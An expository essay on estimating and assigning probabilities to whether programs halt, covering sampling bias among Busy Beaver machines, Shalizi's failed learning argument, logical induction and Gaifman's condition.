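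The order of the guesses matters because an agent that starts with "halts" may have to change its guess twice. If the program keeps running, the agent will have to switch to "never halts" at some point, and the program may then halt after all. If the agent never switches and the program runs forever, no observation can correct it. The agent can bet that the six-state machines that probably halt will do so, but to be sure of being right eventually, it must at some point switch to "never halts" if they are still running.

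Bayes' rule gives a similar guarantee. If a program runs forever, the agent's probability that it halts goes to 0 as long as S(t) goes to 0. If the program halts, the probability becomes 1. The agent does not need to know the true distribution of halting times. A poor choice of S(t) makes its probabilities unreliable before then, but does not change their limits.

The philosophers Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte argued in the 1990s that uncomputability resembles the problem of induction. An agent that has seen a program run for a long time cannot rule out that it will halt, just as a scientist who has seen only black ravens cannot rule out a white one. In both cases, one can ask which methods eventually reach the truth, even if they never provide certainty.

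For always-halts claims, no program can do this. Take any program L that keeps guessing whether other programs halt on every input. Let Q be a program that, on input n, runs L on Q's own text and halts once L guesses "not on every input" at some point after L's nth guess. There are three possibilities:

- If L settles on "halts on every input", Q waits forever on all large enough inputs, so L is wrong.
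- If L settles on "not on every input", Q halts on every input, so L is wrong again.
- If L never settles, it has no final answer.

An agent can run the program on one input after another, guessing "not on every input" while it waits and briefly switching to "halts on every input" each time the program halts. The agent will settle on the right answer if the program fails to halt on some input, but will keep switching forever if the program halts on every input.

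## What a learner infers when undecided programs are dropped, guessed or settled

An agent that has settled some programs can use them to predict what others will do. It might estimate how often programs of a certain kind halt, or look for features that mark the ones that run forever. Both methods need correctly labelled examples. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) points out that running a machine is enough to recognise that it halts, and that the main difficulty is detecting the machines that don't. A label of "never halts" has to come from a proof. The labelled programs are therefore a biased sample, because every halting program eventually gets a label, but a program that runs forever gets one only if the agent's axioms can prove that it does.

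### One hundred machines

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent with a Σ1-sound theory T is studying 100 similar machines. Of these, 20 halt, 5 run forever and can be proved in T to do so, and 75 run forever but cannot be proved in T to do so. The true halting rate is 20%, and the agent wants to estimate it to bet on the next such machine. Suppose the agent has already seen all 20 halting machines stop and has found all 5 proofs.

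If the agent drops the other 75 machines, 25 remain, of which 20 halt, so it estimates that 80% of machines halt. It would get the same estimate by assuming that 80% of the undecided machines halt, when in fact none of them do.

The agent could instead give each undecided machine a 50% chance of halting. The estimate is then 20 + 75 × 0.5, or 57.5%. For any probability q, the estimate is 20 + 75q percent, which is right only if q is 0.

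A stronger theory can supply some of the missing labels. If a sound one proves that 60 of the 75 undecided machines run forever, and the agent drops the other 15, the agent counts 20 halting machines out of 85 and estimates that about 23.5% halt.

But a consistent theory can also prove false halting claims, as PA + not-Con(PA) does. Suppose the agent adopts a theory that wrongly proves that 30 of the 75 machines halt and correctly proves that the other 45 run forever. The agent counts 50 halting machines out of 100. Every machine has a label, but the estimate of 50% is much worse than the sound theory's. Running the 30 machines for longer will never expose the mistake.

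The agent can avoid this error by accepting only the theory's proofs that a machine never halts, and counting a machine as halting only after seeing it halt. The conclusions of those proofs are true if the theory is consistent. If the agent drops the 30 machines, it estimates 20 out of 70, or about 29%. But some machines halt only after more steps than any computer could run. People know that the record six-state machine halts because they proved it. The agent can accept proofs of halting from T, which it trusts on this question, and reject them from theories it trusts less.

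Counting all 75 undecided machines as never halting gives exactly 20%. An agent that knew T can't settle whether these machines halt would count them this way, since a machine whose halting is independent of T runs forever. In practice, the agent doesn't know which machines T can't settle, or whether every machine that will halt has already done so.

### While some machines are still running

Suppose the agent makes its estimate earlier, when 8 of the 20 halting machines are still running. It has seen 12 machines halt and found 5 proofs, which leaves 83 machines undecided.

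| What the agent does with undecided machines | Estimate once all 20 have halted | Estimate while 8 are still running |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 80% | 71% |
| Counts each as half a halt | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| Settles 60 with a sound theory and drops the rest | 23.5% | 16% |
| Settles 75 with the false theory and drops any others | 50% | 46% |
| Counts them as never halting | 20% | 12% |

With the sound theory, the estimate is now too low because the agent has already proved that 65 machines run forever but is still waiting for 8 others that will halt. Dropping undecided machines can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether the agent finds proofs or observes halts faster.

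An agent that assumes nothing about the 83 undecided machines can conclude only that the halting rate is between 12%, if none of them halts, and 95%, if all of them do. As it waits, the lower bound will rise to the true rate, 20%. The upper bound will stay at 95% unless the agent accepts stronger axioms.

It would help to know which 8 of the 83 machines are merely slow, but all 83 are still running and the agent has no proof about any of them. If one of the 75 machines that run forever were given a counter that stopped it after a trillion trillion steps, it would do the same work as before until it stopped. An agent that read the program might notice the counter, but no method of reading programs can always separate slow machines from independent ones, since that would solve the halting problem. Some undecided machines might also have a proof in T that the agent hasn't found yet.

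Counting undecided machines as never halting gives too low an estimate while any halting machine is still running, but the error shrinks as the agent waits. Dropping them or counting half of them as halting leaves an error however long the agent waits. The best value of q at this stage would be 8/83, or about 10%. Estimates based on running times can help the agent choose q, but their accuracy depends on its assumptions about how long programs take to halt.

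*Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) uses a cutoff. It fits a model to the running times of a finite set of programs and treats any program still running after a certain time as one that never halts, while acknowledging that a few of them will halt.

### Labels for real machines

The five-state Turing machines show how large the bias can be, because people now know whether each one halts. Suppose an agent had run all 181 million for 4,100 steps, with no way to prove that any runs forever. It could label only the machines that halted, so dropping the rest would give a halting rate of 100%. If it also had the loop test, it could label about 127 million machines as running forever, and its estimate would fall to 27.6%, compared with a true rate of 26.7%.

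For the harder machines, the same labels are badly misleading. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains that each of the bbchallenge collaboration's tests, or "deciders", specialises in one type of endless run. Suppose a learner gets its never-halts labels only from the loop test and the n-gram test. Among the machines still running after 4,100 steps that neither test can show to run forever, only the 183 that later halt ever get a label. The learner would conclude that all such machines halt, when 97% of them run forever.

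Even the list of machines depends on the labels. The collaboration began with a machine that had no instructions. Whenever a machine halted at a missing instruction, they added a new machine for each way of filling the gap. A machine that runs forever never reaches a gap, so it adds nothing. We therefore can't tell how many machines should follow from one until we know whether it halts. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, this is why the exact number of machines, 181,385,789, became known only once the proof was finished.

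How much the choice of policy matters depends on how many machines are undecided. By BusyBeaverWiki's count, only about one in 25 million six-state machines was still undecided at the end of October 2026, so dropping them, guessing or counting them as running forever has no visible effect on the overall halting rate. But an estimate of the rate among machines that resist the known methods depends almost entirely on that choice.

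Collections of ordinary software have a similar gap. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell if programs halt on every input. They used 2,328 programs from a software verification competition, of which 65.6% do. Every program comes with a known verdict, so the collection leaves out programs that nobody can settle. It also includes programs with deliberately inserted bugs. Because the 65.6% depends on how people assembled the collection, it doesn't measure how often programs in general halt.

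In the same test, a model got full credit for saying that a program can run forever only if it described an endless run that a separate checker accepted. Saying that a program halts required no proof. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the programs that can run forever, but gave an accepted description for only 40.7% of them. A learner that accepted every "halts" verdict without proof, but kept "runs forever" verdicts only if they came with an accepted description, would estimate the halting rate at about 82%.

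### How large the undecided share can be

In the example, T settles only 5 of the 80 machines that run forever. Whether real theories settle so small a share depends on the programming language. One can devise a language in which almost all programs stop at once or get stuck for trivial reasons. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, therefore study "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any given output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language.

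For a slightly narrower class of these languages, they show that every method that never gives a wrong answer leaves at least a certain fixed share of long programs undecided. Running programs while searching the proofs of a sound theory is such a method, so an agent cannot push the undecided share below that level by adopting a stronger sound theory. They do not show how large the share is, and the result does not hold for some ways of writing programs. For example, if a Turing machine's tape is endless in only one direction, most machines soon run off the end, and a simple method settles nearly all of them. For tapes that are endless in both directions, the question was still open in 2015.

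Calude and Jürgensen's *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* makes a stronger claim about arithmetic sentences in general, but the claim is too strong. It holds that the share of true sentences of length n that a sound theory can prove tends to zero as n grows. For any sentence S, however, the theory proves "0 = 0 or S", which is only a few symbols longer than S, so the share cannot tend to zero. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) claims more cautiously that the share of sentences that are true but unprovable stays above zero. Neither claim supports a figure like 75 in 100 for machines.

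Bienvenu and colleagues also work out how long an agent must wait if it counts undecided programs as never halting. To limit the programs that halt after the wait to at most about one in 2^k of all programs up to some length, the agent must wait roughly as long as the slowest halting program of k bits runs. This time grows faster than any computable function of k. The agent's estimate approaches the truth as it waits longer, but no program can compute in general how long the agent must wait for a given accuracy.

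The agent could not infer the halting rate of long programs from complete labels for short ones either. In an optimal language, the share of programs of up to n bits that halt has no limit as n grows. Any computable sequence of estimates of this share is off by at least some fixed amount for all large n.

### Shalizi's abandoned argument

*Gödel's Theorem*, an entry in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, stresses that the theorem applies to deduction from axioms, which is far from our only source of knowledge. In another entry, *Probably Algorithmically True* (2003), written that November, Shalizi argued that we can learn from examples what we cannot deduce. The argument was wrong, as he said when he announced it the same day on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth, in *Learning Your Way Around Gödel's Theorem* (2003).

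The argument is about theorems, but Shalizi noted that it would easily extend to halting. Let D be the function that gives 1 for each theorem of T and 0 for every other sentence. No program computes D, but D sorts sentences into two classes, and neural networks can learn such classifications from examples. Suppose we draw sentences at random and pick the network of a given size that misclassifies the fewest. By a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, as the sample grows, this network's error rate on new sentences approaches the lowest that any network of its size can achieve. Larger networks can approximate almost any function more closely. Increasing the size of both the sample and the network should therefore give programs that come as close to D as we like.

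Shalizi wrote that the argument has a fatal error that cannot be fixed "save on pain of circularity", and a technical step that might be right but needed careful checking. The blog post offered a prize to the first reader to identify both. Neither page names the fatal error, but it is almost certainly in the step that picks the best network. To count a network's mistakes, one has to know which sentences in the sample are theorems. A search through T's proofs will eventually find a proof of any theorem, but it may never end if the sentence isn't one. Only D could supply all the missing labels, and D is what the network was supposed to learn, so the argument fails even if the technical step is correct.

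The argument still fails if the learner trains only on the sentences or programs that have labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem still applies, but it guarantees good performance only on new cases that resemble the labelled ones. In the example of the 100 machines, the rule "every machine halts" is wrong for 20% of the labelled machines and 80% of all 100.

The learner could instead label a program "never halts" if it is still running after t steps. It would then learn which programs halt within t steps, which it could find out by running them. As t grows, these rules approach the truth, because every halting program stops eventually. So a series of programs can come ever closer to the right answers without a neural network. This may be what Shalizi had in mind when he wrote that one of his conclusions was valid but misleadingly phrased.

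This method cannot guarantee how close the learner is. Suppose every program has a known, nonzero chance of being drawn. If the learner could compute, for any given error rate, a value of t that achieves it, it could choose a rate smaller than a particular program's chance and run that program for t steps to decide whether it halts. Since this would work for every program, it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

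Neural networks have since become good at predicting whether programs halt. In tests by Sultan and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that always halt and 0.97 for those that can run forever, on a measure out of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. But researchers can calculate such scores only for programs whose correct answers are known. An agent that used the model's answers to label undecided programs would be assuming that the model does as well on them, and could check this only for programs that someone later settles.

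## What a logical inductor believes about such programs

An agent can assign a probability to every halting claim, including those its axioms never settle, and revise those probabilities as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves that a program can do this while meeting a single condition, roughly that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited money by betting against it.

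Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about facts that are provable but not yet proved. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because every statement implies a provable truth. An agent that follows the theory's rules must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit. Similarly, if a program halts, the agent must be certain from the start that it does, even if halting takes a billion billion steps.

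The traditional argument for these rules is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets on which that person is sure to lose money. Avoiding every such set of bets is too strict a standard for an agent with limited time, because the bookmaker only has to know one theorem that the agent hasn't found yet. In logical induction, the agent only has to withstand bookmakers whose time is also limited, and it may lose some money to each of them, as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

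### Shares, traders and the criterion

We can think of each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share and must buy or sell at that price. The price is the agent's probability for the sentence.

A theorem prover for T adds theorems to a list over time. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

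A trader is a procedure that decides each day, from the prices so far, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It must work out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Without this second restriction, a trader could buy a share whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and no price would stop it from trading.

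Many shares never pay out because T never settles their sentences. To value a trader's holdings anyway, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every "world" still open on a given day, meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds open on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

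For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader spends a fixed amount before the theorem appears on the list. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without further risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that T never settles. Suppose T proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

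### How the algorithm sets prices

An algorithm can compute a logical inductor for any theory whose axioms a program can list. It goes through all the traders in some order and gives each one several budgets, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget in an open world. It then combines the budgeted traders into one big trader, giving smaller and smaller weights to those later in the order. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the big trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the others.

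So the algorithm only has to keep the big trader from gaining. Consistent with that aim, a rule can raise the price of whatever the big trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the big trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.

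The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the big trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Over all days, this adds up to less than $1, so nobody exploits the prices.

### Where the prices end up

The price of each sentence converges to a limiting probability, P∞. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

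The limiting probabilities obey the rules of probability. They are 1 for every theorem of T and 0 for every sentence that T refutes. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that such an assignment amounts to a probability distribution over models of T. For PA, this distribution expresses uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers.

The limiting probability that a program halts is therefore the probability that it halts in a randomly chosen model of T. The model may be nonstandard, and in such a model a program that really runs forever may halt at an extra step.

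### Patterns among programs that T can settle

The criterion's main guarantees concern sequences of sentences that a fast program can write down one after another. It gives no useful guarantee about a single sentence on a single day. If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem of T, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

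To see why, suppose the nth sentence costs less than 95 cents on day n, for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share of one such sentence, wait until the theorem appears on the list, and then buy the next share priced below 95 cents. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk, so its profits would have no limit.

The results about halting take only a line or two to prove. If a fast program outputs a sequence of machines that all halt, T proves that each one does, so the price of "machine n halts" on day n approaches $1. If T proves that each machine in the sequence runs forever, the price approaches $0. An agent could satisfy the first result alone by pricing everything at $1, but satisfying both on every such sequence is harder.

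For example, let machine n generate the Goodstein sequence that starts at n, and halt when the sequence reaches 0. Machine 4 takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps, so nobody could confirm that it halts by running it. But PA proves that each machine halts, so an inductor over PA learns to give "machine n halts" a probability near 1 by day n. PA doesn't prove or refute the claim that all the machines halt, so the inductor's probability for that claim converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

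Another result covers sequences without a usable pattern. If T settles whether each machine halts, 30% of them do, and no trader can pick out a subsequence with a different rate, then the price on day n approaches 30 cents. This is how an agent should treat similar machines that it has had no time to analyse. But the theorem requires T to settle every machine in the sequence, so in the example of the 100 machines, it would not apply to the 75 that T leaves open.

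### "Not within any time you can name"

One theorem does apply to machines whose halting T cannot settle. If every machine in a sequence runs forever, whether or not T can prove it, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "machine n halts within f(n) steps" approaches $0 as n grows.

The proof again uses provability induction. The claim that machine n halts within f(n) steps is false, and checking it is a finite calculation, so T refutes it. The trader only has to write a sentence that contains the program for f, without doing the calculation or even working out f(n). So f can grow enormously fast, and f(n) could be, for example, a tower of n tens.

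The machines in the sequence can all be the same, so an inductor over PA will learn that PA's proof-search machine won't halt within a number of steps equal to a tower of n tens. From some day on, it will price the claims that the machine halts within these bounds near $0. But the limiting probability that the machine halts at all is above 0.

These two facts are compatible. If the limiting probability that the machine halts is 20%, all of that 20% belongs to models in which it halts at an extra step, so running the machine cannot reduce it.

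A low probability of halting within f(n) steps doesn't show that a machine runs forever. Garrabrant and colleagues put such machines in a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that halt after a very long time. The six-state record holder would belong there if nobody had proved that it halts. No computable f is large enough to avoid this problem for machines of every size, because the longest halting time for n states grows faster than any computable function.

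### Trust in consistency

The same method works for claims that a theory has no contradiction up to a given length. Let S be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function. On day n, an inductor over T gives a price to the claim that S has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, and this price approaches $1 as n grows. S can be T itself or a much stronger theory. For example, T can be PA and S can be ZFC, if ZFC is consistent.

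An agent that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do just as well on these claims, but it would do badly on inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions are very long. If a fast program writes down a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "theory n is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, however long it would take to find the contradictions.

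For instance, let theory n be PA plus the axiom that the Goodstein machine for n never halts. PA proves that each of these machines halts, so every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. The trusting agent would accept each theory until it found a contradiction. Eventually, a logical inductor rejects each new theory almost as soon as it comes up.

But none of this makes the inductor certain that PA is consistent, or even guarantees that it assigns Con(PA) a high probability. Con(PA) is a claim about proofs of every length, and PA can neither prove nor refute it.

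### Why an independent claim never reaches 0 or 1

Suppose T cannot settle whether M halts, and the price of "M halts" keeps falling towards $0. A trader starting with $1 spends up to 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on.

| Shares bought | Latest share costs at most | Total spent at most | Net worth in a world where M halts, at least |
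|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 25 cents | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | $0.88 | $2.12 |
| 10 | 0.1 cents | $1.00 | $9.00 |

The trader can never lose more than $1. Since T never refutes "M halts", there is always an open world in which M halts and every share is worth $1. If the price fell to $0, the trader would buy more and more shares and its net worth in those worlds would grow without limit. That would be exploitation, so the price must settle above $0. The same strategy applied to "M never halts" shows that the price of "M halts" must settle below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

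If T leaves M's halting open, M runs forever and the trader's shares never pay out. The trader still wins, but only because the criterion counts gains in worlds that T's theorems have not ruled out.

Suppose a trader acts on the true claim that M never halts by selling one share of "M halts" a day, and the price stays at 20 cents. After 100 days it has collected $20, but in a world where M halts it owes $1 per share, so it is down $80. Its losses in such worlds grow without limit, so the criterion doesn't count it as exploiting the agent. No trader can use a fact about M to push the price to $0 if T will never confirm that fact. A computable reasoner that was certain of every true never-halts claim would lose some of its other good properties.

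How far the limiting probability stays from 0 and 1 depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the sentence φ, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)) if T does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)) if T does not prove φ.

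The coin-toss estimate of Antihydra's chance of halting should keep falling as people follow the sequence further. If PA proves that Antihydra runs forever, the probability that an inductor over PA gives to halting will converge to 0. But if PA can't settle the question, the Occam bounds require that probability to end up at C·2^(−κ) or higher, a fixed number that no further calculation can reduce. The coin-toss estimate concerns ordinary steps, while the inductor's remaining probability is for models in which Antihydra halts at an extra step. An agent that wants to know whether the real machine halts should therefore prefer the coin-toss estimate, with the allowance for hidden patterns discussed earlier.

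Non-dogmatism extends to infinite lists of axioms. If a program can list sentences that are jointly consistent with T, the limiting probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. An inductor over PA therefore gives a positive limiting probability to Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and all the later finite steps being true together. Giving each sentence a positive probability would not be enough to guarantee this, because if each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the probability of the first n would shrink to 0 as n grew.

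### Three base theories compared

What an inductor concludes in the limit depends heavily on its base theory. Suppose PA and ZFC are Σ1-sound, and compare inductors over PA, ZFC and PA + not-Con(PA):

| Claim | Over PA | Over ZFC | Over PA + not-Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halving-and-tripling program halts on 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PA's proof-search machine halts | between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ZFC's proof-search machine halts | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
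| Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 | between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PA's proof-search machine halts within f(n) steps (price on day n) | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

"Between" here means strictly between. The first four rows follow from what each theory proves. PA + not-Con(PA) proves that ZFC's machine halts, because a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZFC. The same theory refutes Goodstein's theorem, because PA proves that the theorem implies Con(PA).

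The last row is the same for all three because the proof that the price approaches 0 requires only that T be consistent and give the right answer to every finite calculation. If PA is consistent, PA + not-Con(PA) meets both requirements, so for each n it correctly proves that PA's machine is still running after f(n) steps. A trader who kept buying shares of "halts within f(n) steps" from an inductor over this theory would lose money on every share.

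So this inductor becomes certain that PA's machine halts, but also learns that the machine won't halt within any computable time. By the same reasoning, the inductor's probability that PA + not-Con(PA) is inconsistent converges to 1, but it learns to expect no contradiction of any computable length.

The difference affects how an agent acts on the probabilities. Suppose it can wait for a prize that arrives when PA's machine halts. With a deadline that a program can calculate, the probabilities from all three inductors eventually favor not waiting. Without a deadline, the inductor over PA + not-Con(PA) treats the prize as certain.

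The false axiom can also mislead the inductor about an infinite sequence of machines. Let machine n search for a contradiction in PA but ignore all proofs with fewer than n symbols. None of these machines halts, but PA + not-Con(PA) proves that they all do, because any contradiction that has a proof also has longer ones. By provability induction, the inductor learns to price "machine n halts" near $1 by day n. If the agent used these prices to estimate how often machines halt, it would make the same error as the agent in the earlier example whose theory wrongly proved that 30 machines halt.

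### Stronger axioms as hypotheses

An agent can keep PA as its base theory and ask what would be likely if a stronger axiom were true. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Early prices can be so inaccurate that this ratio exceeds 1. For example, if "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap it at 1. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor over a theory T on B every day produces a logical inductor over T + B.

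Non-dogmatism lets a logical inductor condition on sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) points out that conditioning can go wrong when an agent has extreme beliefs about such sentences. An agent that priced Con(PA) at $0 would have to divide by 0 to condition on it.

The theorem also covers conditioning on an infinite list of axioms, where the condition on day n is the first n axioms. For example, a logical inductor that uses only the rules of logic becomes a logical inductor over PA when it is conditioned on the axioms of PA one after another.

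If an inductor over PA gives, in the limit, 10% to "PA's machine halts" and 30% to "ZFC's machine halts", then the probability it gives to only ZFC's machine halting is 20%, because the first claim implies the second.

| Hypothesis | Chance that PA's machine halts | Chance that ZFC's machine halts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Con(PA) | 0% | 22% |
| Con(ZFC) | 0% | 0% |
| not-Con(PA) | 100% | 100% |

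The 22% is 20% divided by the 90% chance of Con(PA). Yuan describes conditioning on Con(PA) as excluding every model in which PA is inconsistent. If the inductor conditions on Con(ZFC), its limiting probability of halting is also 0 for every machine that ZFC proves runs forever, since PA + Con(ZFC) proves that each of these machines runs forever.

Conditioning also limits the damage from a false assumption. If an agent conditions on the claim that a machine never halts, and the machine does halt, the conditional probabilities become useless but the unconditional ones are unaffected. The agent doesn't need to keep a separate record of its assumptions, as it would if it had added the claim as an axiom.

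If a reliable logician tells an agent that PA does not prove that M halts, the agent can condition on that report in the same way, which brings the limiting probability that M halts to 0.

The agent still has to choose which hypotheses to condition on. The inductor assigns Con(ZFC) a probability even without conditioning, but that probability reflects little of the case for Con(ZFC). For an inductor over PA, a century of work in ZFC without a contradiction amounts to theorems that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to a certain length, and all of these are compatible with not-Con(ZFC). If the agent trusts ZFC because of what it knows about sets, it has to condition on Con(ZFC) for the inductor's probabilities to reflect that trust.

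### Does Con(PA) help with anything that can be checked?

A comment on the forum post *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* argues that, in the long run, conditioning on Con(PA) makes no difference to how well an inductor predicts what programs do within a computable time. If it did improve those predictions, the agent would have a practical reason to accept Con(PA).

On day n, the inductor can estimate the price that it will give a sentence φ on some later day f(n), where f is computable. According to the comment, this estimate approaches the day-n price of φ whether the inductor conditions on Con(PA) or on not-Con(PA). If so, neither hypothesis would help the inductor predict how its prices will change.

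PA + Con(PA) proves that the algorithm is a logical inductor. According to the comment, it follows that, given Con(PA), the inductor's estimates of its later, limiting and present prices all come close together. The inductor also estimates its present price almost exactly, and assuming Con(PA) doesn't change that. So its estimate of the later price is close to the present price.

The case of not-Con(PA) follows by averaging. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's unconditional estimate of its later price approaches its present price. This estimate is an average of the estimates conditional on Con(PA) and on not-Con(PA), weighted by the probabilities of the two sentences. The average and the estimate conditional on Con(PA) both approach the present price. The estimate conditional on not-Con(PA) must then do so too, because non-dogmatism keeps the probability of not-Con(PA) from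 approaching zero.

The argument about Con(PA) is only a sketch. The commenter says that some error terms may be missing, and marks another paragraph of the same comment as false as written. In that paragraph, the commenter tried to show that an inductor's present price is a good estimate of its limit. The argument about Con(PA) also relies on the limit, so it may have the same problem.

For machines that run forever, the agent doesn't need the sketch. Conditioning on Con(PA) gives a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA), and conditioning on its negation gives one over PA + not-Con(PA). Both theories are consistent if PA is Σ1-sound, so both inductors learn to reject halting within any computable time. The comment would extend this agreement to every sentence's price at computable times, including sentences that follow no pattern.

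### How much the guarantees are worth

All these guarantees concern the long run. Anyone can take a logical inductor, set every price to $0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from those days. The criterion therefore does not constrain an agent's probabilities on any particular day, including the day when the agent has to decide whether to keep waiting for a program.

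A program also cannot calculate how long the agent has to wait. Suppose it could calculate, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were a theorem. One could then decide whether φ is a theorem of T by searching for a proof of φ while also searching, across all margins, for a day after the calculated one on which the price is outside the margin. If φ is not a theorem, the second search succeeds because φ's limiting probability is below 1. For a Σ1-sound T, this would solve the halting problem.

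Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. Each day it simulates more traders and searches for suitable prices by brute force. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but has influenced practical methods for combining many predictors. They suggest trying something similar with simpler traders in a limited field, but leave open whether it would work.

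The algorithm also can't concentrate on one question. An agent that wanted to know whether Antihydra halts couldn't tell it to look for evidence on that alone, and would have to wait while it assigned probabilities to other sentences too.

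## Limits on any computable reasoner

A logical inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA's proof-search machine runs forever, however long the machine runs without halting. Other methods could become certain, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that any program using one has to give up something else. Demski and Scott Garrabrant found that if a program learns theorems by Bayes' rule, someone who chooses which true theorems to show it can push its probabilities up and down at will.

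### Gaifman's condition

If a machine keeps running, an agent should presumably become more confident that it will never halt, and approach certainty if the run goes on forever. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition on probabilities that leads to this. For a machine M, it is

P(M never halts) = lim P(M is still running after n steps) as n → ∞.

The probability that every number has some property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0, 1, ..., n all have it.

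Suppose an agent gives M a 50% chance of running forever. Once M has run for n steps, Bayes' rule raises this to

P(M never halts) / P(M is still running after n steps).

Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards 50%, so the ratio approaches 1. Without the condition, the agent could give 20% to M halting at an extra step in a nonstandard model, leaving 30% for M halting at an ordinary step. Running M can never rule out the extra steps, so the denominator would fall only to 70%, and the ratio would approach 5/7, or about 71%.

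The condition is not enough, because the agent also has to start with a nonzero probability that M runs forever. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent that gives each raven an independent 50% chance of being black. This agent gives zero probability to an infinite run of black ravens, so however many black ravens it sees, it remains certain that some other raven is not black.

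Hutter and colleagues construct a probability assignment that avoids both problems. They use only models in which any two different functions differ at an object the language can name. In arithmetic, a machine that halts in such a model halts at a step the language can name, such as 0, 1 or 2. They list every sentence that holds in at least one of these models and choose one such model for each. The ith model gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it holds.

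This assignment satisfies Gaifman's condition because each of the chosen models does. Each sentence on the list also gets a nonzero probability from its own model. Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment can learn every universal claim that holds in some model of this type if and only if it has these two properties.

The assignment still gives probability 0 to some consistent sentences. One example is the conjunction of a few basic axioms of arithmetic with "PA's proof-search machine halts". If PA is consistent, this sentence is too, but it is true only in models where the machine halts at an extra step, so its probability is 0 under Gaifman's condition. An agent therefore cannot satisfy the condition and also give positive probability to every sentence its axioms fail to refute, even with unlimited computing power.

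### Why no program can satisfy it in full

Hutter and colleagues call their reasoning agent fictitious because no program can carry out many of its steps. Building the list, for example, requires knowing which sentences have a suitable model. They leave open how to approximate the agent in practice. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski showed that no program can produce estimates that converge to the assignment, even slowly.

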